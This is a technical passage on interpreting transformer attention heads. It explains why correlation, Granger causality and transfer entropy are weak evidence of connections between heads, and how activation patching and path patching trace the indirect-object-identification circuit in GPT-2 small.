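Attention heads in the same layer have no effect on one another, but Li and colleagues found that they were still strongly correlated after the correction in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M, a model of the same size and shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, where groups of four heads share key and value matrices, the average size of the correlation between two heads in the same layer was 0.36 if they belonged to the same group and 0.18 if they did not.

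They also used the weights alone to calculate how strongly an earlier head's output could enter a later head's inputs, and compared this measure with the correlations between heads. If direct connections produced most of the correlation between heads, the two measures should rise and fall together. Across all earlier-to-later pairs in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two measures was −0.03, though it reached 0.20 within the middle layers and within the late layers. A high correlation between two heads is therefore a poor guide to whether the weights link them strongly. This weak relation does not prove that the head correlations are spurious, because weights show only which connections are possible.

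Conditioning on an imperfect measurement of the common input does not fully remove its effect on the score. In the common-input network, suppose the analyst can record only C plus independent noise with variance 0.25. Conditioning on this noisy version lowers the score from 0.51 to 0.11 nats, and more data will not bring it closer to zero. With 200 prompts, a score of 0.11 nats would easily pass a significance test.

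Indirect routes also produce positive scores. If A affects B only through a head M, changing A changes B even though A has no direct connection to B. Conditioning on M's full output removes the score. But if M copies A, conditioning on M would also remove the score for a direct connection, as in the copying network. The intermediary may also be a feed-forward network, which an analysis of heads alone leaves out. Li and colleagues omitted feed-forward networks and acknowledge that their correlations cannot distinguish direct interactions from indirect effects or shared upstream influences.

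Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, warned that "spurious causality" could arise when the data omit a series that drives two others. Granger's general definition avoided this problem by conditioning on all past information in the universe. For practical cases, he suggested widening the data set until it includes the missing cause.

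### The conditioning dilemma

An analyst can follow that advice completely in a transformer, because every activation is available to record. But then every score is zero. Let $S$ be the full state of the model just before the sender's layer, meaning the residual-stream vectors at the receiver's position and all earlier ones. Everything the model computes from there on is a fixed function of $S$, including the sender's output $a$ and the receiver's output $b$. Computers store activations with finite precision, so ordinary entropies apply, and

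$$I(a;b \mid S) = H(b \mid S) - H(b \mid S, a) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

This holds for every pair of heads, whether or not changing the sender would change the receiver. It also holds if $S$ is the prompt, which determines every activation in the model. In Granger's version, if the predictor can fit the exact function, both error variances are zero, so the score is the logarithm of 0/0, which is undefined.

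Conditioning on only part of the common input leaves the rest uncontrolled. Suppose two heads in layer 3 both copy "Mary" to the final "to", and a later head B reads only one of them. Conditioning on the residual stream at "to" just before layer 3 does not distinguish the two heads, because the name has not arrived yet. Both get a high score, although one has no effect on B.

Mechanistic Validity's A07 recipe conditions on all the other components that could influence the receiver. In a transformer, those components include everything the sender reads, because all of it remains in the residual stream for the receiver. A complete conditioning set therefore determines the sender's output, so the true score is zero for every connection. A positive result means the set was incomplete or the estimate was inaccurate. Mechanistic Validity advises users to test the recipe's candidates by intervention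 and does not offer the recipe as proof of causation.

A regression can be inaccurate because of its form as well as because of too little data. B's output depends on $S$ through products and a softmax, so a linear regression on $S$ will not fit it perfectly. A's output is also a nonlinear function of $S$, so adding it to the regression may improve the fit by supplying a useful nonlinear term, even if B does not read A. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2012), in *Causal Inference on Time Series using Structural Equation Models*, warn that an analyst whose model is wrong in this way may draw false conclusions without noticing.

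Some conditioning set between these extremes might work. It would have to control for everything that affects both A and B, while leaving variation in A that affects B only through A. Butler and colleagues call a set an adjustment set if, given its values, the observed relation between A and B is the same as the relation under intervention. Whether a set qualifies depends on the causal graph, so to choose one the analyst would already need to know which components read which others, the information the scores were supposed to provide.

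Some deterministic systems avoid this difficulty. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, studied a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. All cells update together, and each new state depends on the cell's own last state and the last states of its two neighbours. Transfer entropy from one neighbour, conditioned on the cell's last state and the other neighbour, averaged 0.521 bits, close to the 0.523 bits given by an information measure based on intervention. Conditioning worked because the neighbour could still vary when the cell's other two inputs were fixed, whereas in a transformer the receiver's other inputs determine the sender.

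The dilemma also removes what would otherwise be the safest observational evidence. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) propose that a causal link should be at least as strong as the information that source and target share, given all the target's other direct causes. If so, a positive score conditioned on all those other causes would imply a real connection. In a transformer that score is always zero, so the rule only requires that a connection's strength be zero or more.

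### When prediction does identify causes

Granger causality can identify causes in systems that meet certain conditions. *Time Series*, a set of university lecture slides (Wünsche, 2024), presents a theorem that assumes each series depends on past values of itself and the others, plus a noise term that is independent of all other noise terms. It also assumes that no variable affects another within the same time step, that the analyst has every series, and that the distribution is "faithful" to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Under these assumptions, one series directly causes another if and only if its past helps to predict the other, given the past of all remaining series.

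Butler and colleagues list the absence of hidden common causes as an assumption of both Granger causality and transfer entropy. An analyst can record a transformer's entire state, but recording only heads, or only one number per head, leaves out most of it. Recording everything satisfies the assumption but raises the problem on the other side of the conditioning dilemma.

The timing assumption holds if layers serve as time steps but fails if tokens do. Peters and colleagues point out that when one series affects another within the same step, each can help predict the other, and a Granger analysis then gives arrows in both directions. Wünsche describes a case in which it gives no arrow, because only the source's present value helps predict the target.

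Faithfulness fails on either time axis because a transformer is deterministic. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. If Y is a fixed function of X, Y adds no information about Z once X is known, so Y and Z are independent given X. The PC algorithm, a standard search procedure, removes a link whenever it finds an independence of this kind. It correctly removes the link between X and Z, since X acts only through Y, but it also removes the real link between Y and Z, which leaves Z without any cause.

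The blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies the argument to neural networks in general. It concludes that no causal graph over the activations can be faithful, because every neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. Granger excluded systems without noise from the start, describing the theory as "not relevant for nonstochastic variables".

Some theorems replace faithfulness with other requirements. Peters and colleagues prove one for models that restrict the form of the equations, and *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data* (2023) proves that Granger causality matches true causation under a separate set of axioms. Peters and colleagues' theorem still requires every variable to have its own independent noise, which attention heads lack.

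Faithfulness can also fail when the variables are whole vectors. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), the entries of a single vector can violate it through deterministic relations, exclusive-or relations or finely tuned cancellations. The output of a head in GPT-2 small has 768 entries, but they are all fixed combinations of the same 64 numbers, so treating the entries as separate variables violates faithfulness even within one head.

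Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on another deterministic system. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of early Apple and Atari computers while it ran three video games. Conditional Granger causality found some real links between parts of the chip and got others wrong. Jonas and Kording could tell the correct results from the errors because they already knew the chip's complete wiring and how it worked.

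### Scores that point backward

Layer order can be used to check observational scores. Within one forward pass, a head cannot influence another head in the same layer or an earlier one, so a nonzero score for such a pair does not reflect influence. GPT-2 small has 9,504 forward pairs and 11,088 ordered pairs of this kind, which an analyst can score from the same recordings without running the model again. The check does not apply across the steps of generated text.

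Positive backward scores, from a later layer to an earlier one, arise easily when tokens are the time axis. Suppose a head in layer 9 responds to a name at the name's own position, and a head in layer 2 attends to the previous token and so responds to the name one position later. The layer 9 head then predicts the layer 2 head's next value because both respond to the same word with different delays, even though no information passes from layer 9 to layer 2.

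Peters and colleagues simulated this kind of delay with a hidden series that affected X after one step and Y after two. In data sets of 1,000 steps, the Granger test wrongly indicated that X causes Y. When the hidden series was strongly correlated with its own past, the test also indicated that Y causes X.

Lizier and Prokopenko found an equivalent of the backward score in their cellular automaton. Influence can travel only one cell per step, but they also measured "superluminal" transfer entropy, over a distance of two cells per step. The resulting pattern resembled the one for neighbouring cells because the distant cell was correlated with a neighbour that did have an effect, and the measure did not control for that correlation. When they conditioned on all the cells that could have an effect, the superluminal score fell to zero.

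Combining measurements from different times into one variable can make a standard causal search infer a link that points backward in time. *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) gives an example in which aspirin at time 0 cures a headache at time 2, and a headache at time 8 causes absence from work at time 10. The search can make this error if one variable stands for headaches at both times. A head's average output over a whole prompt also combines many positions, and its relation to another head's average can mislead in a similar way.

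A positive backward score does not prove that the forward score for the same two heads is spurious. Mutual information is symmetric, so if A drives B, B also contains information about A. Conditioning on the past does not always show which one drives the other. Butler and colleagues give two deterministic equations in which X drives Y and Y has no effect on X. The current value of X can still be calculated exactly from the current and previous values of Y, so Granger causality incorrectly indicates an influence from Y to X.

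Pairs of heads within a layer are a cleaner comparison because neither head can influence the other. However, they receive identical input, which may give them more in common than heads in different layers have. If forward scores are no higher than within-layer scores, they give little reason to infer influence. Higher forward scores would still need testing, because heads in different layers can also share inputs.

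### Predictive transfer and mechanism

Lizier and Prokopenko argue that researchers had confused how much knowing the source helps to predict the target, which they call predictive transfer, with how much changing the source alters the target. In their automaton, large regions repeated a regular pattern. Transfer entropy was close to zero in these regions because each cell's past already predicted its next state, even though changing a neighbour would have changed the cell. Transfer entropy was high along "gliders", patterns that move across the regular background, although the causal effect of one cell on the next was about the same there as in the background. They regard both sets of results as correct. They recommend establishing causes by intervention where possible, then using transfer entropy to study how information moves from those causes.

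James and colleagues object even to the name "transfer". They define information flow as information in the target that comes solely from the source's past. Their counterexample has two series, with X a sequence of fair coin flips and

$$Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$$

James and colleagues give an example in which $Y_t$ is the exclusive-or of the previous values of X and Y. Transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although the past of either series alone gives no information about $Y_t$. The bit comes from the two pasts together, but under transfer entropy it is all attributed to X. In their three-series version, two series jointly determine the third, yet transfer entropy is zero. The measure can therefore overestimate flow or underestimate influence, depending on the system. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but reject its interpretation as a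 mechanism.

They make the same criticism of network diagrams that draw a separate line for each pair. In the three-series example, every pair is independent, so a diagram of pairwise scores would show three unconnected points. For attention heads, such a diagram could leave out two senders whose signals matter only in combination, with one acting through the receiver's queries and the other through its keys.

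*Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism* (Barrett and Barnett, 2013) responds to the objection that Granger causality values do not follow the sizes of the coefficients in the equations that generate the data. Barrett and Barnett reply that Granger causality was never meant to recover those coefficients, and that rescaling a variable changes the coefficients but not the Granger causality. By "effect" they mean the reduction in prediction error. They also defend a score of zero for a source that the target's past fully determines, because in their view such a source has no independent influence.

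That defence is consistent as an account of prediction, and James and colleagues would accept much of it. But "effect" there means something different from what an experimenter measures by replacing a head's output and observing the result. In the copying network, A adds no information about B once C is known, yet flipping A still flips B every time. Barrett and Barnett also limit their claim to autoregressive processes with white-noise residuals, and describe Granger causality as only an approximate measure of causal influence for other processes. Attention heads run on a fixed set of prompts don't meet those conditions, because they are neither autoregressive nor noisy.

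## Activation patching: replacing one head's output

Flipping A showed whether a unit copied A or A's source, which recordings could not show. Activation patching applies this kind of test to a real model. The experimenter replaces one head's output on a prompt with that head's output on another prompt, lets the later layers recompute, and measures what changes.

### Three forward passes

The method needs two similar prompts that call for different answers. For the IOI task, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) changes only the second occurrence of the repeated name. For example, the clean prompt could be the earlier sample prompt, in which John gives the drink and the answer is "Mary". In the contrast prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John". Both prompts must have the same number of tokens so that every position in one has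 a counterpart in the other.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run one of the two prompts again, overwrite one head's output with its saved value from the other run, and let the rest of the pass continue.

The residual stream is a sum, so overwriting head A in the clean run shifts the stream after A's layer by the difference between A's two outputs:

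$$x_i^{\text{patched}} = x_i^{\text{clean}} + \left(a_i^{\text{contrast}} - a_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

Earlier components and the other heads in A's layer keep their clean values, while later components recompute from the altered sum. If A writes the same vector on both prompts, the patch changes nothing, however much the model relies on A. The result therefore concerns only the information that differs between the prompts, which here is the name that occurs twice.

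To survey a whole model, experimenters repeat the third pass for each head. Zhang and Nanda did this for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and averaged the results over 500 prompts.

### The patching score

Suppose the logit difference, always Mary minus John, is 3.6 in the clean run and −3.4 in the contrast run. The experimenter puts one head's clean output into the contrast run, and the logit difference rises to −1.3. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch restores:

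$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}} = \frac{-1.3 - (-3.4)}{3.6 - (-3.4)} = \frac{2.1}{7.0} = 0.30$$

A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full restoration. Some heads have negative scores because they lower the logit of the right name. GPT-2 small has two such heads, 10.7 and 11.10. In their survey, Zhang and Nanda detected both when they used the logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they used the probability of the right name. That probability averaged 0.03 in the contrast run, so no patch could lower the average by more than that.

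The logit difference can also mislead. The contrast run strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In the example, a patch that wiped out all information about the names and brought the logit difference to zero would score 3.4/7.0, or 0.49. Recording the two logits separately helps catch this, because real restoration should raise the logit of "Mary" as well as lower that of "John".

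### Noising and denoising

Putting clean values into the contrast run, as above, is called denoising. It tests whether a head's clean output is enough to bring back the right answer. Noising puts contrast values into the clean run and tests whether the model needs the head's clean output to keep the right answer. The noising score is the share of the gap that the patch destroys:

$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{patched}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{contrast}}}$$

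If patching the same head's contrast output into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.9, the head's noising score is 0.10, compared with its denoising score of 0.30. Both experiments swap the same head's output, but the rest of the model is in a different state in each.

Heimersheim and Nanda use a component C that depends on A and B to show how far denoising and noising can diverge. In an AND arrangement, C works only if both A and B carry the clean signal, while in an OR arrangement it works if either does.

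| Arrangement | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | no effect, since B is still wrong | C fails |
| C = A OR B | C recovers | no effect, since B is still right |

Denoising one component at a time therefore misses both inputs of an AND. Attention heads can form an AND when one sender supplies the signal in a receiver's query and another supplies the matching signal in a key, because the receiver needs both. Noising one component at a time misses both inputs of an OR. Two heads that copy the same name to the final position are closer to an OR, and so is a head paired with a backup head that takes over when the first one fails.

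A successful denoising patch also doesn't mean that the patched component computed the answer alone. Its clean value includes the results of earlier computation, and later components include more of it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together. The contrast prompts are random words. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, while denoising identifies only the neuron. Restoring the head alone fails because the neuron also needs "Peace", but restoring the neuron works because its clean value already incorporates what the head contributed.

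*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that noising and denoising measure different causal quantities. They differ by an interaction effect, which is the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the model. How much this matters in practice depends on the prompts. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the two methods ranked the heads similarly when the contrast prompts swapped the names (rank correlation 0.92), but much less similarly when they used three unrelated names (0.51). An experimenter who reports results from only one method should say which, especially if the contrast prompt differs a lot from the original.

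### What to put in the head's place

The choice of contrast prompt determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same words in Italian locates components that handle the language of the text, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that handle the landmark. Neither finds a component that only detects that the answer should be a place, because all three prompts call for a place.

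The choice of contrast prompt has a large effect even within one task. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second occurrence of the repeated name, they found just one of the three main name-copying heads in GPT-2 small. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three with nearly every version of the method. A head that scores zero with one contrast prompt may still matter, so it is worth trying several.

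The contrast run can use the same text as the original run. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the residual stream at one of ten positions and asked the model which position they had altered. They then replaced one head's output at a time with its output from a run without the added vector. In each of three models, replacing most heads barely changed accuracy, and the largest drops came from replacing one or two heads in a single layer.

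Simpler replacements require only one prompt. Zero replacement sets the head's output to zero, and mean replacement sets it to the head's average over many prompts. Suppose a head directly adds 1.5 to the logit difference on the clean prompt, 0.5 on the contrast prompt and 1.0 on average. Leaving aside how later components respond, the three replacements lower the clean logit difference by different amounts:

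- zero: 1.5
- the mean: 0.5
- the contrast value: 1.0

Zero replacement also removes the 1.0 that the head adds on average, which doesn't depend on who gave the drink. Mean replacement keeps that constant part, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled. But the average of a vector for "Mary" and a vector for "John" may be one the head never writes. A contrast value is an output the head does produce, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over the other two in most situations.

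Denoising can also use mean values. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) took each head's average output over clean translation prompts and patched it into runs on prompts with misleading examples. Only 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, had a markedly larger effect than the rest.

### From mediation analysis to single heads

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated the input text as the cause, like the drug, and a model's internal components as intermediate steps, like the aspirin.

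They used it to study gender bias. One of their prompts was "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which they compared with the same sentence ending in "he". To measure a head's indirect effect, they kept the original sentence but gave that head the attention weights it had on the altered one. This changes where the head attends but not the values it reads there, so it is narrower than replacing the head's output. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads together matched the effect of changing all 144, partly because many of the others had the opposite effect.

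In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a denoising version called causal tracing. They took prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens, so that the model usually no longer predicted the right answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single position in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

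Random noise has since become less popular for creating the contrast run, because it gives the model inputs unlike any in its training data. When Zhang and Nanda instead swapped the subject, for example replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", the peak that Meng and colleagues had reported in the middle feed-forward layers shrank to between a fifth and a half of its height. Causal tracing is still in use. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies it to a newer type of language model and reports the recovered probability as a percentage of the gap.

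*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) shows what patching can establish about individual heads. Busigin and Pinter studied how Llama 2-7B puts together a word that arrives in two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They scored each word by the similarity, late in the network, between the vector at its second piece and the vector the model produces when the word arrives whole. They paired words that share a second piece but differ in how well the model reconstructs them, such as "poor" (0.91) and "error" (0.48). Then they patched activations from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word.

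Over 6,409 such pairs, the average similarity to the successful word was about 0.43 before patching, against 0.95 in the successful run. Patching the output of all the heads in layer 1 closed 53% of this gap. Head 27 alone closed 17%, and heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%. Patching all three closed 39%, more than the sum of 24%, so the separate patches understated the heads' combined effect. Further patches traced the effect almost entirely to the values at the first piece, with hardly any contribution from queries, keys or attention weights. The effect therefore came mainly from differences in the content the heads moved, rather than in where they attended.

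### Reading the effect at a later head

Busigin and Pinter measured the effect on an internal vector instead of the model's answer. The same change turns activation patching into a test of two heads: the experimenter patches the sender and records the receiver. For any quantity $b$ recorded from receiver B,

$$\text{effect of A on B} = b_{\text{patched}} - b_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose head 9.9 gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the contrast run. If patching an earlier head's output from the contrast run into the clean run lowers the weight to 0.35, the patch has produced half of the difference between the two runs.

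The experimenter can measure the effect at several points in the receiver. Its queries, keys and values show where the change enters. Its attention weights show whether a change in queries or keys affected where it attends, since a query can change in a direction that none of the available keys respond to. Its output also reflects changes that arrive through the values without affecting the attention weights. For vectors, the experimenter should record the norm of the difference, $\lVert b_{\text{patched}} - b_{\text{clean}} \rVert$, because comparing the two vectors' norms would miss changes in direction that preserve length, as norm-based scores in observational studies do.

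Zhang and Nanda measured the effect at the receiver in this way for a known part of the IOI mechanism. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads, make the name-copying heads attend less to the repeated name. When the contrast prompt swapped the names, restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads nearly restored the attention of the name-copying heads, and the score for the final answer was 1.04. When random noise replaced the swap, the same patch did not restore their attention and scored only 0.49. The noise had disrupted the name-copying heads in ways that correct input from the S-Inhibition heads could not repair, which helps to explain the low score.

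One patched pass measures the effect on every head in later layers, because they all recompute. In GPT-2 small, 132 heads have at least one layer of heads above them, so 132 patched passes per prompt pair cover all 9,504 pairs of heads. But these measurements are total effects. As Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) stress in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, the experimenter sets the sender's output, but the network determines the receiver's resulting state. A change in layer 3 can reach a head in layer 9 directly or through any of the 60 heads and six feed-forward networks in between. Confining the change to one route requires path patching.

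The experimenter can also check whether the receiver's response affects the answer by patching the sender again while holding the receiver's output at its clean value. Suppose patching sender A alone lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and patching A with receiver B held fixed lowers it by 0.6. The other 1.4 then depends on B's response to A, including its response to any effects of A that reached B indirectly.

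### Why common input drops out

In a patching experiment, the experimenter keeps the prompt fixed and sets the sender's output, so a shared input can no longer make the two heads vary together. Patching also avoids the conditioning dilemma, because it replaces the sender's output with a value from another run while holding the model's state before the sender's layer fixed. However, the resulting combination of activations may never occur on an ordinary prompt, which can make the results misleading.

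Vig and colleagues note that an experimenter can run the same prompt under any number of interventions, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient both drug A and drug B under identical conditions and compare the outcomes. One prompt is therefore enough to show that a sender's output affects a receiver on that prompt. Finding out how common the effect is still takes many prompts, and finding no effect on one pair of prompts does not rule out an effect on others.

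Patching never produces the backward scores that are a problem for observational measures. Because layers run in order, patching a head in layer 9 cannot change any other head in that layer or earlier ones. If one does change by more than rounding error, the code has a bug. To measure rounding error, Kadu and colleagues reran their patches in reverse order with a different batch size and compared the results.

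## Path patching: testing a single connection between two heads

Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name in IOI prompts and patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9 stood out as helping the model give the right answer, but the scores do not show which of these heads use the output of which others. Head 5.5 could act on 9.9 directly or through 8.6, or 5.5 and 9.9 could affect the answer separately. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to distinguish such cases. The experimenter changes the output of one head, the sender, but lets only a chosen receiver respond to the change.

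### Four forward passes

Take head 7.9 as the sender, and the query of head 9.9 at the final "to" as the point where its output may enter. The clean prompt is the sample sentence about Mary and John. For the contrast prompt, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the contrast run lacks the information the task depends on. The test then takes four passes:

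1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the contrast prompt and save the output of 7.9.
3. Run the clean prompt again, giving 7.9 its contrast output and holding every other head at its clean output. At layer 9, compute the query that 9.9 would form from the altered residual stream, and save it.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with a single change: give 9.9 the saved query. Let everything after that recompute, and record the logit difference.

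The effect of the connection is the change in the final result:

$$\text{effect} = \text{LD}_{\text{pass 4}} - \text{LD}_{\text{clean}}$$

If the logit difference is 3.6 in the clean run and 2.9 in pass 4, the effect is −0.7, so the connection normally helps the model give the right answer. Wang and colleagues averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In pass 3, head 9.9 keeps its clean output, like all the other heads, so its altered query affects nothing until pass 4. For the same reason, a single pass 3 can supply the altered queries, keys and values of every later head. The experimenter has to repeat pass 4 for each connection, so it takes most of the compute.

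The receiver can also be the residual stream after the last layer, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure can then stop after pass 3, which measures how much a head affects the answer through paths that don't include any later head.

### What "direct" means

Holding the other heads at their clean outputs blocks every route from 7.9 to 9.9 that runs through another head, such as 8.6. It does not block routes through the feed-forward networks, which recompute in pass 3. Leaving out the rescaling step, which also recomputes, the receiver's input at position $i$ changes by

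$$\Delta x_i = \Delta a_i + \sum_{m} \Delta m_i$$

where $\Delta a_i$ is the sender's contrast output minus its clean output, and $\Delta m_i$ is the resulting change in the output of each feed-forward network $m$ between the two heads. A "direct" connection in this sense is one that does not pass through another attention head.

A sender in layer 3 and a receiver in layer 9 have six feed-forward networks between them. A route can include or skip each one, so the test covers $2^6 = 64$ routes at once. If the 60 heads in between could also respond, there would be almost 24 million routes, even without distinguishing positions or the query, key and value inputs.

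Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads because the IOI task requires moving information between positions, which feed-forward networks cannot do. The receiver may still need these networks to process the sender's output. Knocking out any one feed-forward network after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these lowered the logit difference to −1.1. To test whether a connection depends on the feed-forward networks, an experimenter can repeat pass 3 with them also held at their clean outputs. If the effect disappears, the receiver was responding to something the networks made from the sender's output.

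A clear effect in pass 4 shows that changing what the sender writes changes the answer through this receiver, for these prompts and this contrast. As with activation patching, common input cannot produce the effect. Pass 3 alone supports only the weaker conclusion that the sender changes the receiver's query.

An effect of zero in pass 4 does not rule out a connection. The query may have changed without affecting the answer, or a backup head may have compensated. The effect may also have opposite signs on different prompts, so averaging the logit difference cancels it. The size of an effect also depends on the clean run, since it can include the kind of interaction effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues analysed.

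### The IOI circuit, traced back from the answer

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked back towards the input. At each stage they searched for heads that directly affected the ones they had already found.

Wang and colleagues began by patching the direct path from each head to the logits at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name-copying heads, which the paper calls name movers. On average, they give the right name an attention weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers took the vector at a name's position early in the network, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time for the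 name movers, versus less than 20% for an average head.

Four heads, called the S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), act on the queries of the name movers. Patching all four paths together moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' queries as a group, so the result does not show how the effect was divided among 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

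They did not test the name movers' values, which seemed simply to hold the names. They also left out the keys, reasoning that the right name comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little information about the task. In the sample prompt this is certainly true of the key at "Mary", since no head there can read the later words. But the argument does not cover the key at the second "John", where earlier heads can already detect the repetition.

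For the S-inhibition heads they tested all three inputs, and for the induction heads they reported tests of keys and queries. The results show how much depends on separating them:

| Receiver | Through its queries | Through its keys | Through its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | not tested | not tested |
| S-inhibition heads | no significant effect | 0.10, 5.8, 5.9; also 0.1 and 3.0, with the opposite sign | 0.1, 3.0, 5.5, 6.9 |
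| Induction heads | no significant effect | 2.2, 4.11 | not reported |

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' values but hurt it through those heads' keys. Patching the whole output of 0.1 or 3.0 would combine the two effects into one score, which could make the head look less important than either connection.

The attention patterns of the heads suggest what each group does. In the sample prompt, the circuit works as follows:

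1. At "went", the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 record that the preceding word was "John".
2. At the second "John", the induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) match this record and attend to "went". The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Both groups write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and bring the signal over through their values.
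4. The signal enters the queries of the name movers, which then avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

Path patching located these connections but did not show what information passes along them. The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular position. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from prompts that reversed one and preserved the other. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit. Reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77, and reversing both lowered it to −3.16.

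The position signal originates in the duplicate-token and induction heads. Replacing their outputs with those from prompts with altered positions reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect.

The full circuit has 26 heads, including eight backup heads. With every head outside it set to an average value, the circuit kept a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Wang and colleagues also removed groups of heads from the circuit, in tests where the whole circuit had a logit difference of 2.62. This fell to 0.24 without the S-inhibition heads, 0.60 without the duplicate-token heads, 0.97 without the induction heads and 1.31 without the previous-token heads. It was still 2.11 without the name movers, because the backup heads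 can do the same job. The drops show that the groups matter, but removing a group cuts all of its connections at once, including any that path patching did not find.

If the model avoids whichever name has occurred twice, repeating the right name should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts instead of 0.7%. Mentioning the wrong name an extra time had no such effect (0.4%). They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

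Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked the connections without intervening. They divided the credit for each head's output among the earlier components that contributed to its queries, keys and values, and ranked the earlier heads on 100 prompts. The S-inhibition heads appeared among the contributors to the name movers' queries every time, with a median rank of 1. They appeared among the contributors to the keys 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10, and the induction and duplicate-token heads appeared there even less often. This somewhat supports the decision to leave out the keys, although Chen and colleagues note that a component can contribute a lot without being causally necessary.

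### The same search in other models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) repeated the search in GPT-2 Medium and found the same groups of heads with minor differences. They then traced a second task, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. About 78% of the most important heads were the same in both tasks, but the inhibition heads were of little use in the second. In that task, these heads spread their attention over all the colours, and the model picked the right one only 49.6% of the time.

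This let Merullo and colleagues test the connection from inhibition heads to name movers on a different task. They forced three inhibition heads to attend to the two wrong colours. The name movers' attention to those colours fell, as the IOI circuit predicts, and accuracy rose to 81.5%. Accuracy rose further, to 93.7%, when they also forced attention to the wrong colours in a head that lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. They had to know the right answer to choose the colours, so this is a test of the connection and not a way to improve the model. They left the other heads free to respond, so some of the influence on the name movers may have been indirect.

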